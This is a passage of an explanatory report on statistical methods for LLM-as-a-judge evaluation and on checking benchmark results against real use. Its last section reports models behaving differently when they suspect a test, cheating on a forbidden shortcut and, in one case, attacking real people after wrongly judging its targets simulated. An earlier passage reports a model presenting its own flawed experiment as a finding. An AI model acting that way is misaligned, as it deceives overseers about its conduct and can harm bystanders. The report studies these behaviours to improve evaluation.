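*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples the difference estimator has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. The tuned version has the lowest variance possible for right-or-wrong labels. It can't do worse than human labels alone, since λ can be set to 0. The negative result on Chatbot Arena therefore comes from a weakness of the Rogan-Gladen correction and doesn't show that judges are useless there.

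The same study simulated judges with sensitivities and specificities between 60% and 80% on 2,000 items, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the items labelled by people. The tuned intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of the plain difference estimator. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

Chen and colleagues also analysed Chatbot Arena votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, labelled all the pairs, and the methods used 10% of the human votes. Across 1,000 random splits, the tuned intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, with coverage close to the nominal 90%, while Rogan-Gladen's were 76 to 96 points wide. But the human votes alone, 41 to 49 per pair, would give 90% intervals only about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem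 to have added almost nothing. This isn't surprising, since their values of J were between 0.14 and 0.46.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier result that when an AI judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates, combining its judgments with human labels can at most halve the number of human labels needed. This limit will often apply when evaluating a new top model.

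These comparisons assume that the human-labelled items are a random subset of the items to be evaluated. Chen and colleagues leave distribution shifts between the two sets to future work, so their ranking of the methods doesn't apply when the labels come from the first chatbot and the traffic comes from the second.

### Whether the correction survives a shift

Lee and colleagues argue that Rogan-Gladen is the safer choice under distribution shift. In their simulation, true accuracy was 50% in the judged set and between 25% and 75% in the correction set, and only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased. This result confirms the algebra, but it depends on the most important assumption, that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

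Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, checked the claim on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. They varied the first model's share of wins in the correction set between 30% and 70%, while it stayed near 51% in the test set. Rogan-Gladen's average bias was below 0.7 points. Their own method, a form of conditional calibration that uses the judge's numerical scores, was off by as much as 14 points. But when the sets matched, their method had a typical error of 0.9 points, against 3.2 for Rogan-Gladen. Rogan-Gladen's advantage is more convincing because Landesberg and Narayan found it while testing a competing method of their own, but their result supports it only for changes in prevalence.

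A new style can change the judge's error rates. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) had a language model rewrite replies as stories and asked people to label them again. The new labels completely matched the originals, but the share of harmful replies the judges missed rose by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. Errors also vary by topic and framing. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, 63 of the grader's 76 misses involved educational or explanatory framing, and 118 of its 233 false alarms concerned violence. If a chatbot explained more or discussed violence more, the grader's overall sensitivity or specificity would change, even if its error rates for each kind of reply stayed the same.

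The Rogan-Gladen estimate is 6.25% in every row of the next table, because the detector flags 10% each time and the operator uses the original error rates.

| Real sensitivity | Real specificity | Real share of harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 95% | 6.25% |
| 61% | 95% | 8.9% |
| 85% | 92% | 2.6% |

A 24-point fall in sensitivity does less damage here than a 3-point fall in specificity, because most replies are harmless.

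Comparisons between models are even more fragile. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. Both judges were much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Qwen (J between 0.38 and 0.53) than for Gemma (J of 0.09 and 0.18). When the two models shared one correction set, Rogan-Gladen estimates put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The raw scores also wrongly put Gemma behind, but by less. Tuned estimates with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead to about 14 points.

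### Detecting a change in the judge's errors

The operator can check the assumptions by having people label some of the second chatbot's replies under the original policy, without seeing the detector's verdicts. A random sample would contain few harmful replies, so grouping the replies by verdict and sampling from each group tests the three estimates more precisely.

Suppose people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged replies. If only prevalence has changed, about 53 of the flagged replies and 1 of the unflagged should be harmful. If conditional calibration holds, the numbers should be about 81 and 4. The labellers find 52 and 6. The flagged count closely fits a change in prevalence alone, but the unflagged count does not. If the detector had kept its original error rates, the probability of finding six or more harmful replies among the 100 unflagged ones would be below 0.1%. It would be about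 4% even if the detector's original sensitivity was only 71%.

The operator can now drop all three assumptions and weight the new results by traffic. The harmful share is 0.10 × 52% + 0.90 × 6%, or 10.6%, with a margin of about 4 points. Flagged replies account for 5.2 of those 10.6 points, so the detector's sensitivity has fallen to about 49%, while its specificity is still about 95%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged replies, so further labels should go there.

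Landesberg and Narayan propose a simpler check that needs 50 to 200 new labels per model or setting. The evaluator predicts each human label from the judge's score, subtracts the prediction from the actual label, and tests whether the average difference is zero. They built the predictions on replies from one Llama model and tested them on four other configurations. Three passed, including a larger model. For the fourth, which had instructions to be unhelpful, the predictions were 31 points too high on a 100-point scale. All the configurations answered the same prompts, so checking the prompts for a shift would have missed the problem. The reference labels came from GPT-5 rather than people. The experiment therefore shows that the check can detect disagreement between a cheap judge and an expensive one, but people might disagree with both.

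The judge's errors can also cancel out, leaving an average difference of zero from the human labels. If the judge overrates long answers and underrates short ones, its average may be right for the current mix of lengths but wrong if that mix changes. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, which requires enough human labels in each group.

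If a check with few labels finds no change in the judge's errors, that is weak evidence that they are unchanged. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no significant difference between J for Gemma and J for Qwen with either judge. The models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, yet the shared Rogan-Gladen correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, again with intervals that excluded zero. As with replication sets, the operator should decide in advance how large a change would matter and collect enough labels to rule it out.

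### A doubly robust estimate

If the new replies differ from the old ones in known ways, reweighting the human-labelled items can correct for that, and the judge's ratings can make the result more precise. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine the two. They also allow for raters who differ from the intended population and for ratings that are missing because people dropped out. Their judge is a language model instructed to rate as a person with given characteristics would. The estimate is

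θ̂ = mean of μ̂ over the new items + mean of α̂ · (Y − μ̂) over the old items

Here μ̂ predicts the human rating Y from the content, the rater's characteristics and the judge's rating. The weight α̂ is larger for old items that resemble the new ones and for kinds of items that people often left unrated. It is zero if the human rating is missing.

The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the weights are right. If the predictions are right, their errors average out to zero whatever the weights, so the second term vanishes. Otherwise, the second term measures the predictions' average error in the new setting and corrects for it, as long as the weights are right. The intervals are valid only if the product of the errors in μ̂ and α̂ shrinks fast enough as the data grow, so a good model of one can make up for a mediocre model of the other.

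Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on two sets of real conversations. PRISM supplied 1,000 conversations, which GPT-5 rated for helpfulness in place of human raters. DICES supplied 300 conversations, each with 25 human ratings of harm. The old DICES items each contained one type of harm, and the new ones contained several. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, averaged over different amounts of shift, dropout and judge error.

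| Method | Invented data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned difference estimator | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Doubly robust, weights from separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

Learning the weights directly avoids dividing one uncertain estimate by another, which produces erratic weights, especially for text. The improvement over the tuned difference estimator is very large, but coverage on DICES was 86%, so about one interval in seven missed the true value.

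Most of the judge ratings in these tests were reference ratings with artificial errors added. Coverage on PRISM and DICES was valid once the correlation between these artificial ratings and the reference ratings reached 0.65. In a separate test with real judges on DICES, the correlation with human ratings was 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o-mini. Guerdan and colleagues report that several real judges nevertheless gave coverage similar to that of artificial ratings with a correlation of 0.6.

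The method allows the judge's error rates to differ between the two chatbots if the recorded features explain the difference, such as when the second chatbot writes more fiction. Like any reweighting, it requires overlap between the old and new replies. It also assumes that a given kind of rater would rate the same content the same way in both settings, so it can't correct for labelling shift.

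## Checking benchmark results against real use

The operator of the second chatbot can now estimate how many of its replies are harmful and how many of those the detector catches. But the detector is meant to keep dangerous instructions away from people who would use them, and even perfect agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee that it does. The operator has to study the detector in use to find out.

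### What real use adds

Real inputs differ from test items, and they also change in response to the system. A user who gets no answer may reword the request and try again. If the detector catches 85% of harmful replies and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five harmful replies gets through is 56%. Reviewers may also stop reading flags carefully once they learn that six in seven are false alarms.

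Real tasks are often longer than test items, so small error rates add up. An agent that completes each step correctly 98% of the time, and can't repair its mistakes, will finish a 50-step task only 36% of the time.

Real use also has outcomes that the benchmark doesn't score. A coding benchmark may check only whether a program passes its tests, but the program's maintainers also need to be able to read it.

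Four designs can check a benchmark result against real use. The table lists them from weakest to strongest as evidence of a system's effects.

| Design | Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Specialists judge outputs on real tasks | Whether the outputs meet a professional standard | Whether anyone benefits from them |
| Silent running | The system processes live cases beside current practice, but nobody acts on its output | Error rates and the number of alerts | How people respond to the output |
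| Before-and-after comparison | Researchers compare outcomes before and after the launch | Whether outcomes changed | Whether the system caused the change |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the system | The average effect on the people in the trial | Effects on other people, or of later versions |

The weaker designs are cheaper, and a bad result in one of them can be reason enough to cancel a launch.

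### Expert review of code

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared automated tests with human review of the same code. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its solutions passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 solutions by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and found none that a project could accept as it stood. METR estimated that the four passing solutions needed an average of 26 minutes of repairs, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken people. Zero out of four is weak evidence, though, because it is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 53% for solutions that pass the tests.

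In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from SWE-bench. The maintainers reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models, covering 95 of the issues, and 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know which solutions came from people.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so their decisions are noisy. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. The models' scores were an average of 24 points lower than under the automated tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it.

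METR's standard error for the adjusted gap is 2.7 points, but it doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human solutions. If the maintainers accepted 32 of 47 human solutions, the 95% Wilson interval for that rate runs from 54% to 80%, and the gap could be roughly 15 to 30 points. The automated tests clearly overstate how many solutions a project would accept, but the size of the overstatement is less certain than the standard error suggests.

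Models with similar test results can also differ in ways that matter to maintainers. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, yet METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality. It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and acceptance rates is growing. Across all five models, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but when METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

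METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old, so the gap may differ for current models.

### Expert review of research work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. The group graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average.

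A score of 65% doesn't mean a model can do 65% of the job, since the criteria it meets may be the easy ones, as Hong and colleagues point out. They also note that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on output length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

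The average also leaves out work that models already do well. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. The average therefore understates how useful the models are to Epoch.

In a second round in November, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, not one of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but on Epoch's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. In October, GPT-6 Astra had been ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two had the same average on Epoch's tasks.

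These samples are small. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap over 11 tasks would have a margin of error of about 17 points. A 17-point lead could therefore be due in large part to Epoch's choice of tasks. All 11 tasks also come from one employer. The results give a buyer good reason to try both models on its own work rather than assume that Fable 5.2 will win there too.

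### When experts and outcomes disagree

Experts' judgement of good work may not match the outcome that matters. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, tested this with transcripts of mathematics lessons from American primary schools. They had 16 language models rate the lessons on seven aspects of teaching. They then compared the models' ratings with those of trained observers who had watched the lessons on video, and with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year, adjusted for the pupils' earlier results and circumstances.

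Models whose ratings agreed more with those of the expert observers did not track learning gains more closely, and in many cases their ratings were more negatively related to the gains. A developer who chose a model for its agreement with experts could therefore get one that rated less effective teachers higher. Changing the model or prompt helped little, since these choices reliably accounted for only 15% of the error.

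The learning estimates are noisy, and a year's progress is hard to predict from part of one lesson, so low agreement with them is unsurprising for any rater, human or machine. But noise alone would pull the agreement towards zero and wouldn't explain a consistently negative relation.

### Silent running and the Epic sepsis model

In a silent run, the system processes real cases as they arrive while staff work as before. The second operator's exercise in the previous section, in which people labelled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged replies, was a silent run if the detector blocked nothing during it. Its estimate of 49% sensitivity applies to users who have not yet encountered the detector and so have had no reason to reword their requests.

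The best-known medical example used past records instead of live cases. Epic, an American company that makes patient-record software, supplied hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them.

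| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC reported by Epic | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| AUROC at Michigan | 0.63 |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases with an alert | 843 of 2,552 (33%) |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 12% |

Since the model ranked patients poorly, neither a new threshold nor the recalibration described earlier could have made it accurate. It looked even worse when compared with current practice. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients, so only about one alert in 38 offered a clear chance to improve treatment. Sensitivity alone would not have revealed this, because it counts every case the model catches, including those doctors had already caught.

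The results come from one hospital system and an old version of the model, so they don't describe sepsis prediction today. They also can't show what doctors would have done with the alerts. Doctors might have ignored the 183 useful alerts after so many false alarms, or examined some patients more closely and found other problems.

### Before-and-after comparisons

Suppose the second operator switches the detector on, and complaints about harmful replies fall from 60 in the month before to 40 in the month after. The fall could have another cause, such as a chatbot update in the same month or fewer users. Operators also tend to install a detector after an unusually bad month, so complaints would probably have fallen the next month anyway.

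A comparison group improves this estimate. If complaints about a similar chatbot that had no detector fell 10% over the same period, from 50 to 45, the operator would have expected 54 complaints without the detector instead of 60. The detector's estimated effect is then 14 complaints rather than 20. This assumes that both chatbots would have followed the same trend, which is easier to believe if they did so for several months beforehand. Counts this small also vary a lot by chance, and even the raw drop of 20 has a standard error of about 10.

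### Randomised trials

A randomised trial removes most of these alternative explanations because chance decides which users get the detector. The operator should randomise users rather than individual replies, since a user who encounters the detector once may write differently afterwards. If 2% of users would complain about harm without the detector and 1% with it, the trial needs about 2,300 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

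METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to either allow or forbid AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as a 20% slowdown when AI was allowed. The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, so relying on their reports would have wrongly suggested a speedup. At the time, the best models could complete about half the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

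That result is now out of date, and METR has found it hard to replace. It began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers, but many declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Becker and colleagues think this probably makes the measured benefit too small, since the people who expect to gain most from AI are missing. They also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to time each task. Such trials depend on participants being willing to join either group, and they become less willing as a tool becomes more useful.

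*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 members of the British public. Participants read one of ten medical scenarios and tried to identify the condition and decide what to do. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used any source they liked. The models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases on their own, but participants who used them did so in only about 34%, no better than the other participants.

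The participants were acting out written scenarios, so the experiment only simulated real use. People with real symptoms might ask more questions or take the answers more seriously. The models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at drawing out missing details. But more accurate models alone wouldn't have closed the gap, because the models' own accuracy was already close to the maximum.

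### BenchmarkCards

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, trace this 61-point drop to three assumptions in the original test:

- **Who writes the questions.** Doctors wrote the test cases, while ordinary users leave things out or describe them imprecisely. This accounts for 12 points.
- **How the conversation runs.** The test had one question and one answer, while people talk back and forth with a model. This accounts for 19 points.
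- **Who makes the decision.** The test scored the model's diagnosis, while the experiment scored the person's. This accounts for the remaining 30 points.

Such a split can depend on the order in which the researchers change the conditions. For instance, if vague questions do less harm when the model can ask for details, their share would be smaller in a test that already allowed a conversation. The figures are therefore more reliable for identifying which assumptions matter than for measuring the exact effect of each.

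Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark designers publish a BenchmarkCard, a structured document that states these assumptions. They divide them into task assumptions, about whether the test resembles the conversations in real use, and outcome assumptions, about whether the score measures what matters afterwards. The designers fill in the card once, without having to foresee every use. Anyone considering a deployment then compares it with their own setting. For the detector, part of the comparison could look like this:

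| Assumption | Test on 200 replies | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Task: kind of content | Short answers to direct questions | Many long stories |
| Task: unit of judgement | One reply at a time | Instructions may be spread over several replies |
| Outcome: user behaviour | Users don't react to the detector | Users reword blocked requests |
| Outcome: success | The flag matches the human label | Fewer people obtain dangerous instructions |

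The next steps are to collect data on the task assumptions that don't hold, measure how much performance drops, and improve the system or the test. The evaluator moves on to outcome assumptions only after these steps, because Raman and colleagues think outcome assumptions require studies of real behaviour, including randomised trials. This order saves money because evaluators don't have to run a trial to show that a detector that fails on stories isn't ready.

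They argue that no benchmark can simulate how people respond to a model's advice. The medical experiment partly supports this, since simulated patients did not predict how the human participants would fail. But the claim is too strong as a general rule, because simulations may improve, and evaluators can check them against people, as they can with any other substitute for human judgement. A card is also limited to the assumptions that the designers know they are making. The makers of the X-ray benchmark described earlier could not have listed chest drains before anyone noticed them.

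### When a model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently in a safety test when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation.

This figure doesn't show whether the thought changed the model's behaviour, whether the model would behave worse with real users, or how well it can tell a test from real use. If it had the same thought in 96% of ordinary tasks, acting on the suspicion would make it behave almost the same way everywhere. Suspicion is a problem when it is more common in tests and also affects what the model does.

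A November 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Real tasks presumably have fewer such signs.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. The line may also have hinted at what the testers wanted. But if the effect is general, an evaluation that Fable 5.2 recognises as a test could understate its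 cheating by a factor of about five.

Anthropic's own audit found signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The objection is right, because readers need both to adjust a test result for real use.

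Looking only at cases in which the model didn't mention suspecting a test can leave too few cases to rule out bad behaviour. When a model mentions suspicion in 96% of cases, a test of 500 cases leaves about 20. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, the true rate of bad behaviour in such cases could still be as high as 14%. Those 20 aren't a random sample either, because their scenarios may have been unusually convincing or unusually easy. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down.

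Bad behaviour in a suspected test is harder to dismiss than good behaviour, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do real damage. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

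An evaluator can measure how signs of a test affect a model's behaviour by adding or removing them at random. If behaviour stays the same across many signs, the results are more likely to hold in real use, although the model may still respond to a sign that nobody thought to vary. After release, people can also label a random sample of real conversations, if users' privacy allows it. Detecting rare failures requires a large sample. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

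The same concern applies when the second operator collects replies for the detector. If the test prompts are obviously dangerous, the chatbot may treat them as a test and refuse more often than it would with real users. The harmful replies it does give may also differ from those in real traffic, so the operator should sample replies from ordinary conversations wherever possible.
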